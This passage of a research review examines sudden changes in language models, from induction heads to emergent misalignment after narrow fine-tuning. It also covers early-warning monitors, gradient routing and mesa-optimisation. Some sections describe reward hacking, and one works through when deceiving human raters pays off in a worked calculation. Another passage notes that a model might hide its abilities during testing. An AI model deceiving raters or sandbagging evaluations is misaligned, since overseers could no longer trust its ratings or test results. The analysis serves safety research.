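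The suppressed models also changed suddenly at about step 6,000, when they began to use long-range context. Chen and colleagues tried lifting the penalty at many points, and doing so during this change produced the worst models. Lifting it well before the change did no harm, and lifting it afterwards did only limited damage. This complicates any plan to step in as soon as a dangerous ability starts to form, because intervening then could do the most damage to the model's other abilities. One setting in one small model can't show that the effect is general, but a developer would want to know whether it is before relying on such a plan.

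Chen and colleagues cite the 2022 study as a source of the term "phase transitions" and as an example of a structure that forms suddenly. In an appendix, they list its smeared key experiment, along with work on selective neurons in image networks, among the rare earlier experiments that changed training to test a claim about a model's insides. The methods are very similar. But researchers knew about syntactic heads before induction heads, and Chen and colleagues' result would be the same without the 2022 study, so the induction head finding is mostly an illustration here.

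### Fine-tuning that turns a model harmful

Emergent misalignment is closer to what safety researchers worry about. Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo, Nanda and colleagues note that experts surveyed before the first report of the effect found it highly unexpected.

In 2025, Turner's group built models that show the effect more cleanly. Their models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work, and the smallest had 0.5 billion parameters instead of 32 billion. They could also produce the effect by training a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small addition to a network whose original weights stay frozen. A rank-1 adapter is the smallest kind, and for an input *x* it adds

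(a · x) b

to a layer's output, where *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that training adjusts. The adapter can only detect one direction in the model's internal activity and write one other direction. Researchers who want to know when the model changed can therefore follow the direction of *b* from step to step, which is far easier than following millions of weights.

According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Turner and colleagues found that the directions for misalignment form within a narrow window of training steps, in models of several families and sizes. They could see the change in both the adapter's weights and the model's behaviour. This is the result that most resembles the 2022 finding, because the model's internals and behaviour change abruptly together. It goes further in that the behaviour that changes is harmful.

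Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, developed ways to measure such changes. They borrow the idea of an order parameter from physics, where it shows which state a material is in, as magnetisation does for iron. Their order parameters are plain-English descriptions, and a second language model judges how well the answers fit them. They also use a statistical measure of how much the whole distribution of the model's answers has changed. This measure can detect changes that nobody thought to describe, but it can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones, so the descriptions are still needed.

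Later evidence weakens the case for a sudden change. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments with one adapter and with adapters throughout the network. Narrow fine-tuning did produce misaligned behaviour, but the results were very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. Much of this effect came from differences in response length, and once the researchers evened these out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. They found no reproducible internal change that consistently predicted when misalignment would start.

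People also dispute how strong the effect is. A critical commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about the work of Turner's group, pointed out that the group found a misalignment rate of only 6% when it repeated the original experiment's first set of questions with an open model. Models trained on other data show much higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 27% to 35% for three models, based on eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside the subjects they were trained on.

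Narrow fine-tuning can probably make a model broadly harmful, and in some set-ups this probably happens quickly. It is much less clear that the model's internals give a reliable sign beforehand, since a direct attempt to find one has failed. "Established" is therefore too strong a word for these sudden changes, though *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* uses it, and Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, list them among the things researchers already know.

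The 2022 finding matters little to these experiments. They do not use it directly, because an adapter's direction can turn suddenly whether or not induction heads exist. Nanda's involvement and the habit of looking inside a model for a matching change do connect the two, but these connections come from a shared approach to research.

### Warning before the fact

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour are retrospective. In these studies, researchers take apart the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to saved checkpoints. The same is true of work with the local learning coefficient. Barez and colleagues argue that early-warning signals need testing on changes that haven't happened yet before anyone can consider them reliable.

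The details of the studies above support them. Nanda and colleagues needed the key frequencies from the end of training. Chen and colleagues located each sudden change with a formula that finds the sharpest bend in a curve *f*:

the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula compares the slope after each point with the slope before it, over a gap Δ such as 5,000 steps. It can't be applied to a point until Δ steps later, and nobody can know which bend is sharpest until the run ends. A real warning system would need a threshold set beforehand, and its designers would have to report how many changes it caught and how often it raised a false alarm. None of these studies reports those figures.

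Some researchers have proposed warning signs that developers could monitor during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* predicts that harmful behaviour in a fine-tuned model will appear some time after a peak in the gradient norm, which is roughly how strongly training pushes on the weights at each step. A developer could watch for such a peak without knowing what the model was learning. If the behaviour instead changed at the peak itself, the prediction would be wrong and the developer would have no time to react. The paper also cites a 2026 proposal by Hennick and Corlouer to look for critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point.

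There are also forecasts that do look ahead, and Barez and colleagues describe several:

- Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast which training texts a large model would memorise, using smaller models or an early part of the same run.
- Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.
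- Jones and colleagues estimated how often a model would give rare harmful answers at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested.
- Abahana and colleagues predicted reward hacking from signs such as how far a model had drifted during training. If they took one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their method would rank the first as riskier about 82% of the time, where guessing would manage 50%.

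Most of these forecasts don't follow a circuit as it forms. They extrapolate from smaller models, shorter runs or fewer queries, so they are closer to research on scaling laws than to the 2022 study. An exception is work that uses internal features associated with a model's persona, or character, to predict whether fine-tuning will cause emergent misalignment. Even there, the researchers look for a trait they have already identified.

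Barez and colleagues also describe a complete system, in which developers would set an acceptable range for some quantity and then monitor it at each checkpoint. If the quantity left that range, the developers would intervene, perhaps by changing the data or going back to an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the unwanted ability came back. Barez and colleagues say that no published system does all this at scale.

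Persona vectors are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Movement along a vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the model's character, so developers can monitor it. They can also steer the model along the vector while it trains, which limits how much of the trait it acquires, or use the vector beforehand to pick out training examples likely to shift the model toward the trait. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language, so somebody has to think of the trait first.

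Even a good monitoring system would only help the people who run the training. Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own machine, where the original developer can't monitor the checkpoints. Park, Chauhan and Liu cite a 2023 finding that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, was enough to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

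### Gradient routing and the smeared key

Some interventions don't depend on a warning. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or use gradient routing to confine what the model learns from it to a known part of the network. If gradient routing grew out of the smeared key, as Barez and colleagues claim, it would be the most practical safety method to come from the 2022 study.

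Ordinary training sends an error signal backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to block or weaken that signal along chosen paths, depending on the data. Suppose a developer wants everything a model learns from texts about viruses to end up in one small group of neurons. For those texts, the developer sets the signal to zero on paths through other neurons in the same layers but leaves it unchanged on paths through the chosen group. For all other texts, the signal flows as usual.

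Gradient routing changes how the model's weights are updated but leaves its calculations on a given text unchanged, so Barez and colleagues' description of it as a change to the architecture doesn't fit well. The smeared key does change the architecture. It alters what the attention heads compute on every text, and it doesn't control which data update which weights. Both methods rely on the broad idea that people can arrange training to influence where or when a mechanism forms. The smeared key came first, so "antecedent" is fair if it means an earlier example of that idea, but the masks in gradient routing use nothing from the smeared-key experiment.

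Gradient routing requires the developer to identify which texts carry the unwanted knowledge. This is feasible for virology but much harder for a tendency to deceive, which a model could learn from almost any kind of text.

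## In-context learning as a safety concern: the question of hidden optimisation

Monitoring a model during training covers only changes to its weights, so it can't show what the model will later learn from a prompt. Olsson and colleagues named this as a safety problem, along with the more speculative one of mesa-optimisation, in which a model runs its own optimisation while in use. They thought in-context learning would be an obvious future mechanism for this, "whether or not it does so today".

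### Vouching for a model that learns from its prompt

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses "assurance" to mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. This includes testing its behaviour and understanding how it works, and in-context learning makes both harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts, so testers have to assume that the model will behave much the same on the prompts they didn't try. That assumption is riskier if a prompt can teach the model a task nobody tested. Researchers studying long prompts that weaken a model's safety training have also proposed in-context learning as the mechanism.

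The review by Anwar and colleagues lists 18 challenges, the first of which is that in-context learning is a black box. They ask, among other things, whether it is sophisticated pattern-matching and whether it is due to mesa-optimisation. The challenge doesn't depend on the 2022 finding, and it would be more pressing if induction heads explained none of in-context learning. The finding may have helped to shape the question about pattern-matching, so its influence here should be graded as motivation at most.

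### A learned optimiser with its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimisation. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on the result it produces. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything, whereas the person who designed it did.

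Training is an optimiser because it searches for weights that give a low loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of its search is the mesa-objective. The programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to work well on the training data.

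"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. The system might have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system that had learned to go to red things would navigate skilfully to the wrong place.

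Hidden optimisation raises two safety problems. A network could run a powerful optimisation process that nobody intended, and that process could have the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about objectives that extend to the real world.

### How much a copying circuit rules out

The copying circuit that Olsson and colleagues found resolves this worry for a two-layer model without MLP blocks. It is weak evidence about large models, even if induction heads produce most of the in-context learning score there. Another mechanism could produce the rest, and it could matter for safety even if its share were small. The score is also an average over ordinary text, which is a poor test for a bad mesa-objective. As the maze example shows, a system with the wrong objective can do well on anything that resembles its training data.

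In later work, models trained with HAPAX learned few-shot tasks with hardly any strong induction heads, so explaining the in-context learning score no longer explains few-shot learning. Function vector heads are a better candidate explanation. There is no sign that they perform a search, but researchers know much less about how they compute their output than about how induction heads do.

The definition is also looser than it seems. An induction head comes close to satisfying it, because it searches earlier positions for the one with the highest match score. This gives little reason for worry, since the head ranks positions in a text and not plans. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the kind of coherent objective that concerns them.

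### A gradient step inside an attention layer

Nine months after the 2022 study, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) offered a rival account. It showed that an attention layer can do a step of gradient descent, the method used to train networks, using the examples in the prompt as its training data.

Suppose that a prompt gives N examples, each pairing an input x with an answer y, and the task is to predict the answer for a new input x_q. One approach is to fit a line y = wx. The loss and the change that one step of gradient descent makes to w are

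L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

Δw = −(η/N) Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

where η is the learning rate. If w starts at zero, the prediction after one step is

Δw · x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

An attention head without the softmax (known as linear attention) computes the same thing if its keys are the xᵢ, its query is x_q and its values are the yᵢ. It gives the updated w's prediction directly, without storing w.

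With invented examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.3, the sum looks like this:

| Example | Key (x) | Value (y) | Key × query | Value × (key × query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | | | | 30 |

Multiplying 30 by η/N = 0.15 gives 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same answer, since Δw is 0.15 × (2 + 8) = 1.5, and 1.5 × 3 is 4.5. The right answer is 6. In the same pass, the layer also subtracts the new line's prediction from each example's y, leaving 0.5 and 1. A second layer can repeat the calculation on these remainders, which adds 1.125 and brings the prediction to about 5.6.

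Von Oswald and colleagues then tested whether training produces this solution. They trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of new regression problems, mostly with ten examples each. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, and so did its weights after a simple rescaling. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent, but were described well by a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

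### Induction heads as a special case, and then as a rival

In these experiments, each token contained both x and y, unlike tokens in ordinary text. When the researchers put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to merge them in its first layer and take a gradient step in its second. Training failed when the first layer used linear attention instead of softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues compared this model to the induction circuit, whose first layer also attaches information from a neighbouring token, and argued that the induction head could be a special case of gradient descent.

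The formula above shows why this is plausible. Suppose the inputs are words, coded so that xᵢ · x_q is 1 when the two words are the same and 0 otherwise, and each y is the word that came next. In *Mrs Olwen Thrup smiled . Then Mrs Olwen*, the only earlier pair whose input matches the final *Olwen* is *Olwen* → *Thrup*. Every other term is zero, so one gradient step raises only *Thrup*, as an induction head would.

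The two mechanisms give different predictions when inputs are similar but not identical. An induction head that uses softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the answers it has seen, so in the example with numbers it could never predict more than 4, whereas gradient descent approaches 6.

The follow-up *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) treats the induction head more as a rival explanation. Its models learned to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models do, but the sequences were artificial. In the simplest kind, each item was a linear transformation of the one before, and the transformation was fixed within a sequence but differed between sequences. The first layer again combined neighbouring items, which the researchers describe as exactly the first layer of the induction circuit. They reinterpret the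 2022 phase change as the point at which a model assembles its training examples so that optimisation can begin.

This matters for the 2022 evidence because a previous-token head that appears just as in-context learning improves would fit either account. The prefix-matching test partly distinguishes them by measuring the later head's attention, but it uses random tokens, where looking for exact matches is the best strategy.

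To see what the later layers were doing, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the items had many dimensions, accuracy fell little except when they replaced the first layer. An induction head depends on softmax to pick out a single match, so these models were probably doing something else. That would make sense, because few earlier items are close to the current one in high dimensions, so finding the nearest match works badly and fitting a linear model works much better. The prediction error of standard three-layer and seven-layer transformers also fell with context almost exactly as it would after three or seven steps of the algorithm the researchers proposed.

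The 2023 models could also do few-shot regression without having trained on it, though their error rose briefly before it fell. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the rise to the first layer, which joins every neighbouring pair of tokens and so also matches each answer with the next, unrelated question. Language models sometimes show the same early rise, which is suggestive but indirect evidence that they work this way.

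Both studies use the 2022 finding mainly as a comparison. Their proofs and regression results would still hold if that finding were false, so "motivation" is the closest grade.

### Whether pretrained language models do this

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that two claims have been confused: that some transformer, with suitable weights, can learn in context by gradient descent, and that models trained on natural text do. They think the evidence supports only the first, because the models in the earlier work were trained on the same kind of task used to test them. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) similarly objects that such work shows what transformers can represent, not what training finds. That is unfair to von Oswald's group, who trained their models and compared the weights,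 though only on artificial data.

One of the weaker arguments from Shen and colleagues concerns the weights of LLaMA-7B, an open language model. They calculate that the hand-built solution would require over 99.99% of the key and query weights to be zero, and find that far fewer are close to zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that their construction isn't unique, because only the products of certain weight matrices have to match. Two matrices full of non-zero numbers can have a product that is almost all zeros, so the count of zeros in each matrix is weak evidence against this kind of solution.

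Their argument from order is stronger. A step of gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably, and more than when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the examples with methods that do depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent, though a network could still run an approximate optimiser whose inputs depend on position.

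They also compared the model's predictions after reading the examples with its predictions after fine-tuning on them. The ten most likely next tokens overlapped less between these two conditions than between two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning was also usually less accurate than giving the model the examples in its prompt. On the news task, fine-tuned accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512.

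This is good evidence that reading examples isn't the same as fine-tuning the whole model. It has little bearing on the proposal from von Oswald's group that the weights being optimised are temporary and exist only in the model's activity while it processes a text. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by fine-tuning part of a single layer, but acknowledge that they could not search all the possible sub-models. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis". Their study cites Olsson and colleagues only as one example in a list of explanations of in-context learning.

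### Different data, different mechanisms

Research since then has mostly moved away from looking for a single mechanism. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) describes earlier work in which transformers perform something like gradient descent on linear regression, but develop induction heads when the task is to learn which token follows which. Its title refers to a third algorithm, mirror descent, which is related to gradient descent. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes another variant for classification. Model size may also matter. Shen and colleagues report that Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like an exact least-squares solver.

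If the mechanism of in-context learning depends on the training data, language models probably have several, since their training text contains repeated names, lists, tables and worked examples. Induction heads could then account for most copying while another part of the network fits a small model to the numbers in a table, though nobody has shown that a large language model does this kind of fitting.

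A network that runs gradient descent internally would be a mild case of what Hubinger and colleagues feared. They count learning algorithms as optimisers, so it would qualify, although a single step is hardly a search. The 2023 experiments are evidence for their first problem, unintended optimisation, because next-token training produced an optimisation process that nobody had designed. They are not evidence for the second, a learned objective that differs from the training objective. The networks' objective was to predict the next item from the earlier ones, which is what training rewarded, and the model each network fitted internally lasted only as long as the sequence. The experiments show no sign of an objective that concerns anything outside the text.

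Some developers may build in such an optimiser deliberately. Von Oswald and colleagues designed an attention layer that solves the least-squares problem exactly, and *MesaNet* (2025) builds in-context optimisation into language models with up to a billion parameters. Its 145-million-parameter model, trained on 50 billion tokens, averaged 33.3% on one group of benchmarks, compared with 28.9% for a recurrent model called Hawk, but did slightly worse than Hawk on another group. Developers of such a model at least know where the built-in optimiser is and what it minimises.

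## Arguments that dangerous capabilities may appear suddenly

Some safety researchers think that dangerous abilities, including unwanted optimisers, may appear too suddenly for developers to notice them while they are still weak and easier to deal with. They point out that some abilities appear abruptly, either partway through training or from one model to the next larger one. If dangerous abilities can do the same, a test that finds nothing in an early checkpoint or a small model gives limited assurance about later or larger models. Developers would then need safeguards in place before the abilities appear.

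Safety writers who argue that dangerous capabilities may appear suddenly cite induction heads mostly in passing. The formation of these heads seems like natural evidence for the argument because it is one of the best-documented sudden changes in language models, but it differs from the change that worries those writers most.

### An argument older than the finding

The argument was published almost five months before the 2022 study first reported the phase change. It appeared in Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 commentary *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, on the website of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Steinhardt uses emergence to mean a change in the kind of behaviour that results from varying a quantity, as when raising the temperature melts ice. His examples from machine learning include few-shot learning and arithmetic. He adds that emergent behaviour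 "often quickly manifests at some threshold", though not always.

Emergence and suddenness are therefore separate ideas. A farming village that grows into a town with specialised trades changes in kind, but the change may take a century. The safety argument depends on changes that are both emergent and fast.

In a later essay, Steinhardt supported his expectation of further emergence with four examples from the history of machine learning. In two of them, cheaper storage and faster hardware made new methods practical. The third was few-shot learning in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The fourth was grokking, the only one that happens within a single training run, as the formation of induction heads does. In an appendix, he conceded that extrapolating from four cases was "pretty sketchy" and that they might be cherry-picked. He therefore looked at other sciences, found that emergence was very common there,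 especially in biology, and concluded that people should expect it in machine learning by default.

That is a sensible way to choose a starting assumption when there is little data. But it gives a base rate for emergence in general, which is weak evidence of how often such changes are sharp and even weaker evidence of how often they are dangerous.

### How safety writers cite induction heads

In their 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues refer readers to one of Steinhardt's blog posts for a general discussion of phase changes. Steinhardt cites the study in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, where he proposes two rules for predicting new abilities. First, if an ability would lower the training loss and current models lack it, later models will probably acquire it. Second, as models grow and train on more data, complex strategies tend to replace simple ones.

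Steinhardt cites the 2022 finding under the rule about training loss. He argues that in-context learning fits this rule because a model that can tell what task a text involves will predict the rest of the text better. He adds in parentheses that Olsson and colleagues had linked one kind of in-context learning to a bend in the loss curve.

By the test used for other works, the parenthesis is an illustration, since the essay would read the same without it. Steinhardt uses it to show that people could have predicted an ability because it lowers the loss, not to show the danger of surprise, although his rule doesn't predict when the ability will arrive. Later work has also weakened the example. The jump in the in-context learning score mostly reflects copying, and Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot learning in larger models depends much more on function vector heads than on induction heads.

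Grokking supports Steinhardt's argument more strongly. His main example for the rule about competing strategies is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This makes small models worse, apparently because their own steps mislead them, and makes very large models better. But there the people writing the prompts chose to switch strategies. For a switch that happens inside a network, he points to the cleanup phase in the grokking study, which he co-wrote with Nanda and others.

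Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023) exactly a year after the induction head study. In it, the company claims that large models differ in kind from small ones, including through "sudden, unpredictable changes". It gives no example in that passage, and induction heads would have been a poor one because a two-layer model has them too. Later, Anthropic warns that the signs of a pessimistic scenario, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe, may also be sudden and hard to spot. It concludes that it should assume it could be in such a scenario until it has good evidence otherwise.

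Anthropic gives sudden change as one reason to build large models, because researchers can't study capabilities that small models lack. Someone else could accept that capabilities may appear suddenly and conclude that nobody should build large models yet. Anthropic acknowledges this tension and says it must avoid letting safety research speed up the release of dangerous technology.

Kendiukhov (2025) makes the most enthusiastic claim in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, calling the study of how models develop "a cornerstone of proactive AI safety" and comparing the analysis of finished models to an autopsy. If researchers could identify a circuit for deception, for example, developers could watch for it during training and penalise its growth. Barez and colleagues found that no published system does this at scale.

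Kendiukhov discusses the 2022 phase change in a section on emergent abilities, which he defines as abilities that seem absent in smaller models and suddenly appear in larger ones. He then reports that the in-context learning score reaches about 0.4 nats regardless of model size, so the phase change does not fit his definition. But he also suggests thinking of emergence in terms of training rather than size, which would make the example fit better.

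Kendiukhov bases his safety arguments on other findings, including that in-context learning can fade during long training. He argues that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, steer the model through its in-context learning, so further training could replace a general principle of harmlessness with a list of memorised rules. But these methods mainly work by changing the weights, and the fading appeared in models that labelled handwritten characters whose labels never changed. It is reasonable to worry that safe behaviour might not last through further training, but these results only weakly support that worry.

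He uses the induction head finding to illustrate his safety argument. If the finding were false, he would have to revise his account of the field's history, but his reasons for monitoring training would stay the same.

Barez and colleagues also discuss induction heads alongside safety. Their case study ends a section called "Phase Transitions and Emergence", and the next section is about using learning dynamics for safety. They are more cautious than Kendiukhov about the implications, stressing that researchers have almost always found the internal signs of a change only after the change had happened.

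### Change during training and change with size

Olsson and colleagues raised a safety concern about behaviour that changes from one model size to the next, but almost all their evidence is about changes during training.

If an ability appears partway through a training run, the developer can save checkpoints, compare those from before and after the change, and go back to an earlier one. But if it appears only above a certain model size, no checkpoint of a smaller model will have it.

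Kendiukhov gives two examples of abilities that seem to depend on model size, taken from a list of more than 100 that Jason Wei and colleagues compiled in 2022. Few-shot arithmetic appeared in a model with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The ability to do well on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, appeared in a model with 175 billion parameters, trained with about 3.1 × 10²³ operations.

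Training takes a roughly fixed number of operations per parameter for each token. Both models used about 1.8 trillion operations per parameter, so they must have read about the same amount of text. The larger model therefore gained its ability on MMLU from its size, not from longer training. Induction heads, by contrast, form at a similar point in training in both small and large models.

A sudden change during training can, however, be hard to distinguish from one that comes with scale. Suppose a developer trained four models on one, two, four and eight billion tokens and tested each only at the end. The first two would lack induction heads and the last would have them, so the developer might conclude that induction heads emerge with scale. Some other abilities that seem to depend on size could also appear suddenly during training, and researchers would have seen this if they had looked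 at more checkpoints. This is the best argument for treating induction heads as relevant to the argument about scale, but it can't apply to pairs of models that read the same amount of text.

The induction case is better evidence that tests on small models can be informative. In the notes to a BlueDot Impact podcast, Steinhardt himself warns against overstating the problem, arguing that empirical findings often hold very far from where researchers made them, even across phase transitions. Induction heads are a good example. Someone who had studied only two-layer models would have known roughly when the jump would come in a model with 13 billion parameters, and how large it would be.

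They would have been less successful with few-shot learning, because induction heads matter less to it as models grow. A researcher who studied only the smallest of Yin and Steinhardt's models would have greatly overestimated the importance of induction heads in the larger ones.

### Whether sudden abilities are an artefact of the test

People also dispute whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow, or only seem to because of how researchers score them. Suppose a model must produce a ten-token answer, each token has the same probability of being right, and the test counts an answer only if all ten are right. Gradual improvement in that probability could then look like a sudden jump in the test score.

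| Probability that each token is right | Loss per token | Answers scored as right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90.4% |

The loss per token falls by almost half between the first two rows, but the test score barely changes. The score then climbs from about 3% to 90% while the loss falls by about the same amount again. A researcher who plotted only the test score would see an ability appear suddenly.

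Kendiukhov writes that some researchers call emergence a "mirage" for this reason and expect smooth progress on continuous measures. According to him, Du and colleagues tested that claim in a 2024 study and still found sharp jumps on such measures. He also mentions analyses of loss that found hidden improvement before an ability seemed to emerge. Both findings can be true, since some abilities may jump while others only appear to.

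Induction heads support the view that some sudden changes are real and not produced by the choice of metric. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and the prefix-matching score measures a share of attention, so neither depends on a pass/fail threshold. The change is visible even in the ordinary training loss. Chen and colleagues found similar evidence in their work on grammar in BERT, where the changes remained abrupt on continuous scores. But all these results concern change during training, so they don't show that any ability jumps with model size.

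How abrupt the change looks also depends on the scale of the plot. Olsson and colleagues put the change in a window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is the second percent of the run for their large models. On a plot of a whole run with evenly spaced tokens, almost anything that happens that early looks sudden. On a scale where each step doubles the training text, the change takes up to one full step. The change is also modest in size. Before this window, the model typically gives the correct 500th token at most about 1.16 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, and afterwards about 1.5 times.

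Kendiukhov thinks training loss could help resolve the dispute. According to research he cites, a model stays at chance on a difficult task until its loss falls below a critical value, and then improves steadily. If researchers could find these values for classes of ability, they could forecast roughly when each would appear during training. Induction heads don't fit this pattern. The phase change comes after about the same number of tokens in large and small models, although loss falls faster in large models beforehand and is probably lower when the change begins. For this ability, the amount of training text is a better predictor than the loss.

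The ten-token example and the induction circuit both require several things to go right together. In the ten-token example, the model's accuracy on each token improves steadily whether or not the whole answer is right, so measuring single tokens gives a warning. But the parts of the induction circuit can't improve much until the others work, so even a measure of a single part can jump, as the clamping study found.

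A dangerous ability could develop gradually or suddenly. Steinhardt expects language models to learn planning because people write with plans in mind and write about other people's plans, so even partial skill at planning should help a model predict text. If he is right, planning should improve piece by piece, as single tokens do in the example. An ability that a model learns only from rewards for complete success might be more like the induction circuit, because a half-built version would get no reward. This is speculative, but it suggests that researchers should ask whether the parts of each ability are useful on their own, rather than whether abilities in general emerge suddenly.

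### A threshold that comes from the reward

Steinhardt makes his most specific argument for sudden danger, which doesn't involve circuits, in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. He considers models trained on human ratings of their answers. He defines deception as fooling or manipulating the rater instead of doing the task, because this earns at least as high a rating. The definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive.

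In his example, ratings run from 1 to 7. A good honest answer typically gets 6, a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if nobody notices, and a deceptive answer gets 1 if somebody does. If the model gets away with deception with probability *p*, deception pays when

6.5p + 1 × (1 − p) > 6, which means p > 5/5.5, or about 91%

If deception succeeds 90% of the time, its average rating is 5.95, so training favours honesty. At 92%, the average is 6.06, and training favours deception. A model might therefore show no blatant deception until it was already very good at it.

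Steinhardt qualifies this by noting that some questions are easier to deceive people about than others, so a model would start with the easy ones. The table uses invented numbers to show how much difference that makes. In the last column, the log-odds of success are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1.

| Typical chance of getting away with it | Share of answers where deception pays, if all questions are alike | The same share, if questions vary |
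|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 73% | 0% | 10% |
| 88% | 0% | 38% |
| 95% | 100% | 76% |
| 98% | 100% | 96% |

The change is then less sudden, but still steep. Deception would be worthwhile on one question in a hundred when the typical chance of success was 50%, and on three in four when it was 95%.

The first column matters most for safety because the model's skill at deceiving people rises throughout. A developer who waited for deception to appear in ordinary use might see very little until late, while one who instructed the model to deceive raters and recorded its success rate could see that rate climb towards 91%. This test works only if the model performs as well as it can when instructed, and a model concealing its abilities might not. Measuring the skill directly still seems to give better warning than waiting for the behaviour.

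In the same essay, Steinhardt cites evidence that could support either a sudden or a gradual onset of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found that it emerged as systems had more training time, larger networks or finer control over their actions. Gao and colleagues found that the amount of reward hacking followed smooth scaling laws. Steinhardt thinks there is a more than 50% chance that emergent deception and emergent optimisation will both lead to reward hacking in future models. He acknowledges that neither ability has to emerge, since the loss could stop falling or other abilities could explain its fall.

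The threshold in this argument comes from how people reward the model. It does not depend on induction heads, and it would exist even if every circuit inside the network developed smoothly.

### What a testing schedule would have to catch

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic announced plans to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate both the models' abilities and their safety. A rule like this requires safeguards to be in place before the ability appears, as the argument from suddenness recommends. The rule makes sense if a model could cross the threshold between two tests, even without a theory of how abilities form.

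The induction case helps show how close together the tests would need to be. The small models in the 2022 study had a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, so 40 or 50 of them fell inside the phase change. If a developer now trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, and the change still took 2.5 billion tokens, it would last 36 minutes and end less than 0.1% of the way into the run. Larger batches would delay it, but it would still come very early. Tests at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the run would all find induction heads already formed.

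The developer could instead save ten checkpoints for each doubling of the training text. Going from 2.5 billion to 10 trillion tokens takes about 12 doublings, so the run would need about 120 checkpoints. This schedule would catch the formation of induction heads, and any later change that takes up a similar proportion of the training so far. But the last two checkpoints would be about 670 billion tokens apart, nearly a week of training. A late change that took only 2.5 billion tokens would almost certainly fall between two checkpoints, and the developer would find it up to a week after it was complete.

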